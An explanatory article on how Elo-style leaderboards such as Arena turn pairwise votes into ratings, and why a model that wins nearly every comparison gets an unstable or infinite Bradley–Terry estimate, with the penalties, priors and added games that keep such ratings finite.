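# Rating models that win nearly every comparison on Elo-style leaderboards

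## How pairwise votes become ratings

Elo-style leaderboards rank AI models by their results against one another. People vote for the better of two models' answers to the same prompt, and a statistical procedure turns the votes into one rating per model, on a scale that comes from chess. The best-known of these leaderboards is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which the academic group LMSYS opened in spring 2023 and which later became a company. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, uses the same calculation for some of its rankings, according to its *Methodology*.

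Elo-style ratings work best for models of similar strength. They are harder to interpret for a dominant model, one that wins all or nearly all of its comparisons. The votes make its rank clear, but its distance from the other models is hard to estimate because the estimate depends on a handful of losses, and sometimes there are none.

### From a prompt to a table of wins

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A user types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site offers no ready-made prompts because it aims for varied questions that resemble real use. The user can continue the conversation until one model seems better, then votes for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while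 the models were anonymous count towards the rankings.

After a vote, Arena draws a new pair of models, even if the user stays in the same chat. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which analyzes votes from April to July 2025, the winning answer becomes part of the context for both new models. About 70% of the votes in that dataset were the first in their session.

Arena discards some votes before it calculates ratings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a filter for repetitive prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and another for users who try to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4%. A third filter excludes people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-to-one chats, a tenth of which it converts into battles. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven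 LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

After filtering, each battle is recorded as two model names and an outcome. If the order of battles does not matter, the ratings can be computed from a table of wins for each pair alone. The programmer Clayton used this fact in *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* to reduce about 1.7 million battles among 138 models to some 22,000 distinct combinations of pair and outcome, each with a count.

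Here is an invented table for three models, in which every pair met 100 times:

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 77 | 88 | 165 |
| Model B | 23 | – | 77 | 100 |
| Model C | 12 | 23 | – | 35 |

With a schedule this even, total wins would be enough to rank the models, but real schedules are far from even. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 9,241,799 votes and 427 models, which make about 91,000 possible pairs. Arena retires older models from battles, so a model it withdrew in 2023 has never faced one from 2026. Ranking both on one list requires an assumption about how results against different opponents relate to each other.

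### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

Arena takes that assumption from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, building on work by Ernst Zermelo in the 1920s. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Put another way, the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning equals a − b. (Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.)

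This is a strong assumption because it makes odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula predicts that A will beat C at 9 to 1, even if A and C have never met.

The formula is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. Each battle becomes a row with one column per model, containing +1 for the first model in the battle, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. With four models, a battle between the first two gives the row (1, −1, 0, 0). Multiplying each entry by its column's weight and adding the results gives the difference between the two models' weights, which is the quantity in the Bradley–Terry formula. The fitted weights are therefore the strengths, and LMSYS could compute them with an off-the-shelf routine.

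Strengths in this form are small numbers, often between −3 and 3. To make them look like chess ratings, Arena rescales them:

rating = (400 / ln 10) × strength + constant

The factor 400 / ln 10, about 173.7, makes a gap of 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. In a note on extensions of its method, Arena describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000. That is correct only because the code puts the ln 10 elsewhere. In a copy of the LMSYS program on Hugging Face, the entries in each row are +ln 10 and −ln 10 instead of +1 and −1. Using +1 and −1 and then multiplying by 400 would stretch every gap by a factor of 2.3.

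On the Elo scale, the probability that the higher-rated model wins depends only on the rating gap:

P(higher-rated model wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

| Rating gap | Predicted win rate | Odds of winning | Expected losses in 1,000 battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 500 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 360 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 | 240 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 | 91 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 | 10 |
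| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 | 1 |

Each additional 400 points of rating lead divides a model's odds of losing by ten. Increasing the lead from 0 to 400 points removes about 409 expected losses per thousand battles, while increasing it from 800 to 1,200 removes about nine. Above a 50% win rate, each further percentage point therefore takes more rating points than the last. Going from 50% to 51% takes 7 rating points, and going from 98% to 99% takes 122.

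Leading models on Arena's text leaderboard are close together by this measure. In November 2026 the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rating of 1,527 and led the next by 7 points, which corresponds to winning 51% of battles between the two. Its lead over the fifteenth model was 34 points, which corresponds to a 55% win rate. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which contained the group's first published table, rated nine models from about 4,700 votes. The gap between first and last was 311 points, which implies a win rate of 86%. A dominant model belongs much further down the gap table, where a win rate has to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point to give a useful estimate of the gap.

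### Online Elo and the batch fit

Arena did not begin with a logistic regression. For its first months it used the procedure that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess in the 1960s, which processes games one at a time. After each game, both players' ratings change according to the rule

new rating = old rating + K × (score − expected score)

Each vote changes a model's rating by a fixed number, K, multiplied by the model's actual score minus its expected score. The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected score is the win probability implied by the two models' current ratings. The LMSYS program started every model at 1000 and set K to 4. When two new models met, each had an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gained 2 points and the loser lost 2. A model rated 400 points above its opponent would gain 0.36 points for a win but lose 3.64 for a loss.

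This online Elo suits chess well. Players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more, and organisers can update the two players' ratings without consulting anyone else's results. K determines how quickly old games lose influence. The US Chess Federation varies K with a player's experience, so a newcomer's rating moves faster than a veteran's.

LMSYS had trouble finding a good K. Ratings varied considerably, and a K small enough to stabilize them would also keep strong new models from rising quickly. The group shuffled the battles into 1,000 orders and combined the results. This made the ratings stable, but the confidence intervals from the same shuffles were too wide because they reflected the variation caused by updating ratings after each battle.

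In December 2023, with more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, LMSYS switched to a batch fit of the Bradley–Terry model. A batch fit uses all the battles at once, regardless of order, to find the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of ratings that makes the observed votes most probable. The update post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, gives two reasons why the chess procedure was a poor match for language models. LMSYS has the complete record of battles, so it doesn't need a decentralised rule. Most models also stay the same after release, so there is no reason to favour recent battles.

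The two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost identical rankings, but the new intervals better reflected the uncertainty in each rating. Newly added models with few votes had wider intervals than the others. Because of the assumption that models do not change, LMSYS also began listing different versions of GPT-4 separately instead of pooling their votes. The March 2023 version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the older one.

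A later study supports the move away from online Elo but also found problems with its replacement, Bradley–Terry. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Elo rankings depended heavily on how users configured the system. Bradley–Terry rankings could be accurate, but only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a newer model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, another rating system for competitive games, gave the most consistent results. The warning about newer models is especially relevant to dominant ones, since models often look unbeatable after a short run of wins.

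### Ties and anchors

The Bradley–Terry formula covers only wins and losses, but users often choose neither model. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) identifies this as a shortcoming of the Elo approach, since ties make up a notable portion of human judgments. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. The LMSYS program treats "both are bad" the same way, although a user who chooses it may mean something quite different from a draw between two good answers.

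The off-the-shelf regression accepts only whole wins and losses, so LMSYS counted every battle twice. A win became two wins, and a tie became one win for each model. The blog walkthrough *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) shows a later version of the code that does the same in the table of wins, adding twice a model's wins to its ties. Counting every battle twice doesn't change the best-fitting ratings.

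Because a tie counts as half a win and half a loss, it lowers a dominant model's rating. A record of 99 wins and one tie counts as 99.5 wins and half a loss, so the model's estimated chance of winning is below 100%. In general, ties narrow large rating gaps.

The other convention sets the constant in the rescaling formula. Win probabilities depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, and votes cannot determine the constant. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero in their equations. Leaderboard operators usually fix the rating of one model, called an anchor, and rate the others relative to it. The early LMSYS program fixed llama-13b at 800. LMArena fixed mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1 at 1114 in its analysis of votes up to July 2025.

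Online Elo did not need an anchor, a model whose rating is fixed to set the scale, because each model gained the points its opponent lost. The average therefore stayed near the starting value of 1000, and the nine ratings in the first LMSYS table average 999. In that table, llama-13b had a rating of 932 and the leader, vicuna-13b, had 1169. Subtracting 132 from every rating would have put llama-13b at 800 and vicuna-13b at 1037 without changing how often either was expected to win.

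A model's rating depends partly on how the scale is set, and only the gap between ratings reflects the votes. Arena had a similar problem on its separate leaderboard for AI agents, which scores models on their behaviour during tasks. A model's score there could drop just because the field's average had changed, so in November 2026 Arena tied the scores to a set of established models (Releasebot, *Arena AI Release Notes*, 2026).

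### The fitting equation

At the maximum-likelihood estimate for the Bradley–Terry model, each competing model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, with ties counting as half a win. The predicted number is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities of winning across all its battles.

Online Elo, the rule used in chess, updates ratings after each game using the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The batch fit uses all the games together to find ratings at which these differences sum to zero for each model.

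The three-model table above illustrates the condition. Suppose A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, so that A beats C at 9 to 1. Over 100 battles per pair, the formula predicts 75 wins for A against B and 90 against C, a total of 165. It predicts 25 wins for B against A and 75 against C, a total of 100, and 10 wins for C against A and 25 against B, a total of 35. All three totals match the table, so these odds are the maximum-likelihood solution. They put A 191 points above B and B 191 above C. With C as the anchor at 1000, the leaderboard would show 1382, 1191 and 1000.

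The individual results differ from the predictions. A beat C 88 times, two fewer than predicted, and beat B 77 times, two more. With a fixed schedule, only each model's total wins affect the ratings. If A had beaten C in all 100 of their battles but had beaten B in only 65, and B had also beaten C 65 times, the totals would again be 165, 100 and 35. The ratings would therefore be the same, despite A's perfect record against C.

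Arena's current calculation is more elaborate. LMArena's open-source package for it gives more weight to models with fewer battles and can adjust for features such as answer style. With weights, the same condition applies to weighted wins.

Under this condition, a dominant model's rating is very sensitive to single votes, and a model that never loses has no finite rating. If a model wins 998 of 1,000 battles against a single opponent, the rating gap that reproduces its record is 1,079 points. If it wins 999, the gap is 1,200. That one extra win adds about 120 points, whereas going from 500 wins to 501 between two evenly matched models adds 0.7. If the model wins all 1,000, the fit has to predict a 100% chance of winning. The formula gives 99.9% at 1,200 points and 99.99% at 1,600, but no finite gap gives 100%.

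## Why a model that never loses has no finite rating

An undefeated model has no maximum-likelihood rating, because a higher rating always makes its record more probable. Suppose a model has won all 100 of its battles against opponents who share a single rating. With a 400-point lead, it has a 10 in 11 chance of winning each battle, so its chance of winning all 100 is (10/11)^100, or about 0.007%. Larger leads raise that chance:

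| Rating gap | Chance of winning one battle | Chance of winning all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90.9% | 0.007% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 37% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,600 | 99.99% | 99.0% |
| 2,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

The last column approaches 100% without reaching it, so a larger lead always fits a perfect record better. But the improvement soon becomes tiny. A perfect record over 100 battles is strong evidence against a 400-point lead, but it hardly distinguishes a lead of 1,600 points from one of 2,000.

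The opponents do not need to be equally strong for this to happen. If one model's strength rises slightly while the others stay put, the logarithm of the likelihood changes at the rate

slope = actual wins − expected wins

The fitting equation in the previous section sets the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a model's strength to zero. For an undefeated model, this slope equals its expected number of losses, which is above zero at any finite strength, so no finite rating solves the equation. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimate as diverging to infinity.

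The standard fitting algorithm, which Zermelo published in 1929, shows the divergence step by step. As *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) sets it out, the algorithm gives each model a positive number π, and the ratio of two models' numbers is the odds of one beating the other. It then repeats this update:

new π = wins / (sum over opponents of battles / (π + opponent's π))

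If the opponents of the model with 100 wins are held at π = 1, the right-hand side is 100 / (100 / (π + 1)), which simplifies to π + 1. Each pass therefore adds 1 to the model's odds of winning. Starting from even odds, its rating reaches 800 points after 99 passes and 1,200 after 999, and it keeps rising without limit.

### Ford's condition

Zermelo's data came from the 1924 New York chess tournament, according to *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026). Zermelo, and later L. R. Ford Jr. in a 1957 paper, identified when such data give finite ratings. However the competitors are split into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit both with proving that this condition is necessary and sufficient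 for a unique solution.

Ford's condition can be pictured as a network in which an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of every battle. The condition holds if the arrows lead from every model to every other model, directly or through other models. Mathematicians call such a network strongly connected. An undefeated model has no arrows coming in, so no path leads to it and the condition fails.

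Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, so a tie adds an arrow in both directions between them. A single tie with a model in the main group gives a finite rating to a model that won all its other comparisons.

A winless competitor also breaks the condition, and its rating falls without limit. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives the example of American football's NFL, where each of 32 teams meets only 13 others. The Detroit Lions won no games in the 2008 regular season, so the league's results had no finite maximum-likelihood solution. Yan adds that the condition usually holds when there are few competitors and each pair meets often.

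Checking for models with no losses can miss an infinite rating gap, because a whole group can be undefeated against the rest. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give an example with four teams. Teams a and b play each other twice and win once each, as do c and d. The only other game is between a and c, and a wins. Every team has at least one win and one loss, but neither c nor d has beaten a or b. The fit therefore puts a and b infinitely far above c and d.

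The same thing could happen on a leaderboard if a developer released two models far ahead of the field. Suppose they split 100 battles against each other 60 to 40 and win all their other battles. One has 40 losses and the other has 60, so neither looks undefeated in a table of total wins and losses. The 60–40 result puts one of them 70 points above the other, but their lead over everyone else is infinite.

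Butler and Whelan's test for this follows the arrows and records which teams can reach which others. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of competitors, so the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard would take about 78 million steps, which is little work for a computer.

### What separation leaves determined

In logistic regression, statisticians call this problem separation, and A. Albert and J. A. Anderson classified its forms in 1984. In Bradley–Terry terms, the classification depends on which scores the models can have without any battle's winner scoring below its loser. If some set of scores puts the winner above the loser in every battle, the data are completely separated. If no set does that, but some set puts the winner above the loser in some battles and ties them in the rest, the separation is quasi-complete. If the condition holds only when all models have the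 same score, the data overlap and finite ratings exist.

A leaderboard with one undefeated model normally shows quasi-complete separation. The other models have all beaten one another, directly or through a chain of wins, so their scores must be equal, but the undefeated model's score can be higher. Complete separation would require a leaderboard with no upsets.

Butler and Whelan show what the fit can still determine about any two models, A and B:

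| Chains of wins between A and B | Fitted chance that A beats B | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| In both directions | Between 0% and 100% | Finite |
| Only from A to B | 100% | Infinite |
| In neither direction | Any value | Undetermined, including which is higher |

The last row matters when two undefeated models have never met, because their order is then unknown too. Even if one has won 1,000 battles and the other ten, maximum likelihood does not rank the first above the second.

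Ratings within the main group can still be estimated. Butler and Whelan remove the battles that the fit predicts with certainty, then estimate the remaining strengths as usual. A leaderboard can therefore publish reliable gaps between ordinary models and rank one undefeated model above them, provided that its anchor is an ordinary model. If it held the average rating constant instead, every ordinary rating would fall without limit as the top one rose. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend holding the average of the strengths constant because it minimises the total variance of the estimates, but their result assumes data that meet Ford's condition. When the condition fails, they suggest analysing the two groups separately, which is statistically sound but doesn't produce the single list that leaderboard readers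 want.

Butler and Whelan offer another finite summary, the share of games a team would win if it played every other team equally often. They count an undetermined matchup as 50%. In their four-team example, a and b each score 83% and c and d each score 17%. But every model that the fit predicts will beat the whole field scores 100%, whether its true lead is 800 points or 2,000.

### When the condition is likely to hold

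Ford's condition can be checked only after the votes are in, but Bong and Rinaldo study how likely it is to hold, given the models' true strengths and the planned pairings. They weight each link in the comparison graph by the number of battles between the two models times p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one beats the other. A link is therefore weak if the models have few battles or a large gap in strength. An even battle adds 0.25 to the weight, one across an 800-point gap adds about 0.01, and one across a 1,200-point gap adds 0.001.

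Algebraic connectivity measures how well these links hold the network together, and it is zero when the network splits into separate pieces. Bong and Rinaldo prove that if the weighted network's algebraic connectivity is at least 2 ln d, where d is the number of models, the probability that Ford's condition fails is at most 2/√d.

With Arena's 427 models, 2 ln d is about 12 and the bound on failure is about 10%. The network's connectivity cannot be much higher than the total weight of any one model's links, so the theorem applies only if every model's link weights add up to about 12 or more. For a dominant model, that total is slightly less than its expected number of losses, so the guarantee covers a leaderboard only if its top model is expected to lose at least a dozen battles.

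This guarantee is cautious, and a dominant model can have a finite rating with far fewer expected losses. If there are no ties, a model rated 800 points above all its opponents has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of winning all of 1,000 battles, the minimum number of votes for Arena's leaderboard. At 1,200 points, the chance is 37%. Infinite estimates become a practical problem when a model is expected to lose only about once in its whole record.

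Bong and Rinaldo also show how the pairings affect the spread of strengths that still allows finite ratings. If every pair of models meets the same number of times, finite ratings are very likely as long as the odds of the best model beating the worst grow more slowly than d / ln d, where d is the number of models. If only a random fraction of pairs meets, this limit shrinks in proportion. A larger field allows a wider spread because each model appears in more comparisons. These results describe rates of growth, so they give no exact cut-off for a leaderboard of a particular size.

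A wide spread in strength is less of a problem when there are models of intermediate strength. A model from 2023 may have almost no chance against the leader, but it can win some comparisons against slightly better models, which can win some against better ones still. A dominant model has no rival close to it in strength, so only its own rare losses connect it to the rest.

### How much one loss matters

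A single loss to a model in the main group makes the rating finite. If all the opponents have the same rating, the estimated gap is

gap = 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses)

| Losses | Gap after 100 battles | Gap after 1,000 battles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite estimate | No finite estimate |
| 1 | 798 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 676 | 1,079 |
| 3 | 604 | 1,009 |
| 5 | 512 | 920 |
| 10 | 382 | 798 |

Doubling the number of losses lowers the gap by 120 points, and doubling the number of wins raises it by the same amount. For a model with 99 wins and one loss, a second loss lowers the gap by 120 points, and the model needs 99 more wins to recover them. Ten more wins would add only 17 points.

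So most of the information about the size of the gap comes from the one battle the model lost. If that voter had chosen a tie, which counts as half a loss, the estimate would rise from 798 points to 920. If the voter had chosen the dominant model, there would be no finite estimate. A misclick or an unusual prompt could change that vote. Such estimates are therefore very uncertain, as a later section on confidence intervals explains.

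### Online Elo on a winning streak

Online Elo, the chess procedure that Arena used at first, always gives a finite number because each game moves the ratings by a limited amount. Suppose two models start with equal ratings and one beats the other every time. With K = 4, the first win opens a gap of 4 points, and each later win adds less:

| Consecutive wins | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 250 |
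| 1,000 | about 655 |
| 10,000 | about 1,063 |
| 100,000 | about 1,465 |

The rating gap can grow without limit, but each further 400 points takes roughly ten times as many wins. After 100 straight wins, the gap is 250 points, which implies that the model would win only 81% of future battles.

That number depends heavily on the settings. With K = 32, the same 100 wins would open a gap of about 620 points. If the model beat 100 different newcomers instead of one repeated opponent, it would lead the next newcomer by about 154 points with K = 4, because no opponent's rating would have time to fall.

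A single loss also changes online Elo much less than it changes the batch fit. If the model loses the hundredth battle instead of winning it, the online gap is about 241 points, only 8 lower than after a perfect run, while the batch estimate falls from infinity to 798. For a dominant model, this stability comes from small steps and a short history, so the running total has not yet reached the gap that the results support.

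### Why software can still print a number

Fitting programs approach the best ratings in small steps, and many stop when the slope of the likelihood falls below a set tolerance. For an undefeated model, the slope never reaches zero, but it soon falls below the tolerance. The program then stops and prints whatever rating it has reached.

If a program raised an undefeated model's rating gradually until the slope per battle fell below 0.0001, it would stop with the model about 1,600 points above its opponent, assuming there was only one. With the same votes, a tolerance of 0.000001 would give a lead of about 2,400 points, and 0.00000001 about 3,200.

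When finite ratings exist, the tolerance matters far less. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, the user eduagarcia noticed that Arena's published ratings of March 2024 differed slightly from those in its public notebook. The reply attributed the difference to numerical error in the fit, which used 511,252 battles. Setting the tolerance to 0.00000001 changed Claude 3 Opus's rating from 1254.64 to 1254.40.

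Some programs instead stop after a maximum number of steps. With a limit of 100 passes, Zermelo's algorithm would give the undefeated model in the earlier example about 802 points, a rating that depends on the chosen limit. Butler and Whelan write that such a procedure usually reaches its limit because no finite estimates exist.

Different programs can therefore give very different answers to the same data. A help page from UCLA demonstrates this by running a quasi-completely separated dataset with ten observations through older versions of four statistics packages. The separated variable, X1, has no finite coefficient, while the other, X2, does:

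| Package | Coefficient of X1 | Coefficient of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| SAS | 6.97 | −0.121 |
| SPSS | 17.92 | −0.121 |
| R | 19.18 | −0.121 |
| Stata | omitted | −0.121 |

If the X1 coefficient were a Bradley–Terry strength, it would correspond to about 1,210 Elo points in SAS and 3,330 in R. The X2 estimates agree because the data still determine that coefficient despite separation, just as they still determine the gaps between ordinary models. SAS printed a warning that the estimate might not exist. R's only warning was that some fitted probabilities were numerically 0 or 1, which a leaderboard's automated program could easily miss.

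A finite rating can also come from a regularization penalty that the user did not choose. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, which LMSYS used, applies one by default. The early LMSYS program preserved on Hugging Face does not turn it off, and its settings give a gap of about 1,020 points when one model has beaten another 100–0. The later code that bryanyzhu reproduces disables the penalty and sets the tolerance to 0.000001.

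A fit labelled maximum likelihood may still include a penalty. The software package documented in winference's *Bradley-Terry Model*, for example, adds a small one by default. Penalties can be a sensible remedy, as the next section explains, but readers need to know when a fit includes one.

Refitting with a tighter tolerance will often reveal that a rating depends on the stopping rule, because the rating jumps by hundreds of points. It will not reveal a penalty, because a penalty creates a real finite optimum that the program reaches every time. Tracing the chains of wins, as Butler and Whelan do, detects the problem in both cases because it uses only the votes.

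## Penalties, priors and added games that keep ratings finite

A leaderboard can give an undefeated model a finite rating by adding to the fit a penalty on extreme strengths, a prior that treats them as unlikely, or a few fictitious games that count partly as losses. These methods are often the same calculation under different names. The model's rating depends heavily on how strong the penalty or prior is, or on how many games are added.

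Take a model that has won all 100 of its battles against one opponent, whose strength the fit holds at zero. If the model's strength is s, its expected number of losses is 100 / (1 + e^s). This is also the slope of the log-likelihood, which pushes the rating up. A penalty counts in the other direction, and the best-fitting strength is the point where the two slopes match:

100 / (1 + e^s) = slope of the penalty at s

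Multiplying s by 173.7 converts it to Elo points. The table shows the results for five remedies, which the rest of this section defines:

| Remedy | Equation for s | Rating gap | Chance of a 100–0 record at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared strength | 100 / (1 + e^s) = s | 584 | 3% |
| Absolute value of the strength | 100 / (1 + e^s) = 1 | 798 | 37% |
| Newman's prior | e^s = 101 / 1 | 802 | 37% |
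| Firth's correction | e^s = 100.5 / 0.5 | 921 | 61% |
| 0.01 times the squared strength | 100 / (1 + e^s) = 0.02s | 1,151 | 88% |

Every row uses the same votes, so the 567-point gap between the lowest and highest estimates comes entirely from the choice of remedy.

### Squared and absolute-value penalties

A squared penalty, also called ridge or L2, subtracts λ times the sum of the squared strengths from the log-likelihood, where the constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. For a model with strength s, the penalty's slope is 2λs, which grows in magnitude as s moves away from zero.

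With λ = 0.5, the slope is s. At a strength of 3, the example model's expected losses are 4.7, more than the slope of 3, so the fit raises the strength. At a strength of 4, its expected losses are 1.8, less than the slope of 4, so the fit lowers the strength. Expected losses equal the slope at a strength of 3.36, or 584 points. With λ = 0.01, they are equal at 6.63, or 1,151 points.

Using a squared penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any votes, that strengths follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1 / (2λ). For λ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 174 Elo points, so only about two models in a million would be more than 800 points above the centre. That is a poor assumption for a leaderboard that might contain a dominant model. For λ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 1,228 points, and about a quarter of all models would be more than 800 points above the centre. That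 is also implausible, but the assumption is weak enough that a modest number of losses can override it.

The squared penalty is easy to compute and always gives one finite solution, but it acts most strongly on the models furthest from the centre. With λ = 0.5, the fitted rating implies three or four expected losses in the 100 battles that the model won.

An absolute-value penalty, also called lasso or L1, subtracts λ times the sum of the strengths' absolute values. Its slope is λ at any distance from zero, so an undefeated model's expected losses equal λ. With λ = 1, the example gives the same 798 points as an unpenalised fit to a 99–1 record.

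This penalty shrinks large gaps less but can erase small ones. With λ = 1, a 51–49 record against the opponent at zero gives a strength of exactly zero, and a 60–40 record gives 63 points instead of 70. On a leaderboard whose top models are a few points apart, the penalty could produce artificial ties.

Arena's note on extensions of its method allows either type of penalty to prevent overfitting and ensure a unique solution. For the second type, the printed formula uses the square root of the sum of squares, while most software uses the sum itself. The note mentions that the RedTeam Arena and Agent Arena projects used these extensions, but gives no value for λ.

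### One fictitious win and one fictitious loss

*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, by M. E. J. Newman, proposes a prior based on each player's chance of beating an average player. Before any games, Newman treats every value of that chance between 0% and 100% as equally likely. Converted to strengths, this gives a logistic distribution:

prior density of s = 1 / ((1 + e^s)(1 + e^(−s)))

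The two factors in the denominator correspond to one loss and one win against an average player, whose strength is zero, so using the prior is the same as adding these two fictitious games to every model's record. In the example, the opponent is already at zero, so the record becomes 101–1 and the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(101), or 802 points.

Newman's faster version of Zermelo's algorithm adds the same fictitious games to its update. With π standing for e^s, the update for a model whose opponents are all at π = 1 is

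new π = (1 / (π + 1) + wins / (π + 1)) / (1 / (π + 1) + losses / (π + 1))

With 100 wins and no losses, this equals 101 from any starting point, so the calculation reaches the answer in one step. Without the two added terms, the denominator would be zero.

Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, describes a whole family of such priors, in which each team gets η wins and η losses against a fictitious team of strength zero. The example then becomes (100 + η) wins and η losses:

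| Fictitious wins and losses (η) | Rating gap after 100–0 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 921 |
| 1 | 802 |
| 2 | 683 |
| 5 | 529 |

A set of American college hockey ratings from 1993 used η = 0.5, according to Whelan. If an undefeated model has many wins, halving η raises its rating by about 120 points, the same as doubling its wins.

Fictitious games are easy to explain, and an operator can add them to the data without changing the fitting program. They also limit how strongly the prior can pull a rating down. Under Newman's prior, that pull is never stronger than that of a single loss, however far the model is from the centre, while the pull of a squared penalty keeps growing with distance. Newman's prior implies that about 1% of models would be more than 800 points above the centre, so it treats a dominant model as unusual but plausible.

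The prior slows fitting. Newman tested the faster algorithm on simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, and it needed an average of 12 passes without the prior and 185 with it. Whoever fits the ratings must also choose the number of fictitious games, which affects an undefeated model's rating as much as its number of real wins does.

### The Jeffreys prior and Firth's correction

The Jeffreys prior derives the amount of shrinkage from the model itself. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the planned games would determine the strengths. For two models, the information from n battles is n × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the first one wins. The prior therefore adds

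½ ln p + ½ ln(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood, which is the same as half a win and half a loss. The record in the example becomes 100.5–0.5, and the rating gap is 921 points.

The statistician David Firth arrived at the same formula in 1993 while working on bias in maximum-likelihood estimates. In logistic regression, these estimates tend to be too far from zero in small samples, and Firth's correction removes the largest part of that bias. It also gives finite estimates under separation, which has made it a common remedy in medical statistics. The R package BradleyTerry2 offers bias-reduced estimation for paired comparisons, according to *Bradley-Terry Models in R*.

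With more than two models, Firth's correction spreads fictitious games over the battles that took place, giving more weight to those that most affect the estimates. It is therefore no longer equivalent to adding half a win and half a loss against an average player. The number of fictitious games equals the number of free strengths, so a leaderboard with 427 models and one anchor would get 426. An undefeated model's battles can receive a large share of these games because few other results determine its position.

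The main advantage of Firth's correction is that the operator doesn't have to choose a penalty. It also adds relatively little for a model with many wins and losses. But the amount of shrinkage depends on the schedule, so two models with the same record can receive different corrections if they met different opponents. The correction also removes bias only approximately. For a model with no losses, the figure of 921 points still results mostly from adding half a loss.

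### Adding a constant to the win table

Another approach adds a small number, ε, to the cells of the table of how often each model beat each other model. If the operator adds ε for every pair, including pairs that have never met, every model has a fictitious win and loss against every other, so Ford's condition for finite ratings always holds.

Yan attributes this method to a 2000 paper by Conner and Grant and shows that it can change the ranking. In a four-player example, player 2 is about 101 Elo points ahead of player 4 when ε = 0.1, but about 5 points behind when ε = 0.5.

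The effect also grows with the number of models. If a leaderboard with 427 models added half a win and half a loss to every pair, each model would gain 213 fictitious wins and 213 losses. If all its opponents had the same rating, a model with a 100–0 record would lead them by only 67 points.

Yan's alternative adds ε only to pairs that have met. It gives finite ratings as long as the comparison graph is connected, meaning a chain of battles links every pair of models regardless of who won. In the same four-player example, the ranking stays the same for six values of ε from 0.001 to 2, but the rating gaps change. The first player beat the fourth in their only meeting, and the gap between them falls from 1,200 points at ε = 0.001 to 70 at ε = 2.

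Yan also states that when ordinary maximum-likelihood ratings exist, the adjustment does not change the ranking. This cannot hold for every value of ε. Suppose model A has beaten C in two of three battles, and model B has beaten C in 180 of 280. Without the adjustment, A is 120 points above C and B is 102 above. With ε = 1, A's record becomes 3–2 and its lead over C falls to 70 points, while B's record becomes 181–101 and its lead falls only to 101, so B now ranks above A.

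Under Yan's method, the rating also depends on how many different opponents a model has faced. With ε = 0.5, a 100–0 record gives a lead of 921 points if all the wins came against one opponent. If the wins are spread evenly across 20 equally strong opponents, the method adds ten fictitious losses and the lead falls to 417 points. With one win against each of 100 opponents, the lead is 191. The method would therefore shrink newcomers' ratings most on leaderboards that test them against a wide range of opponents.

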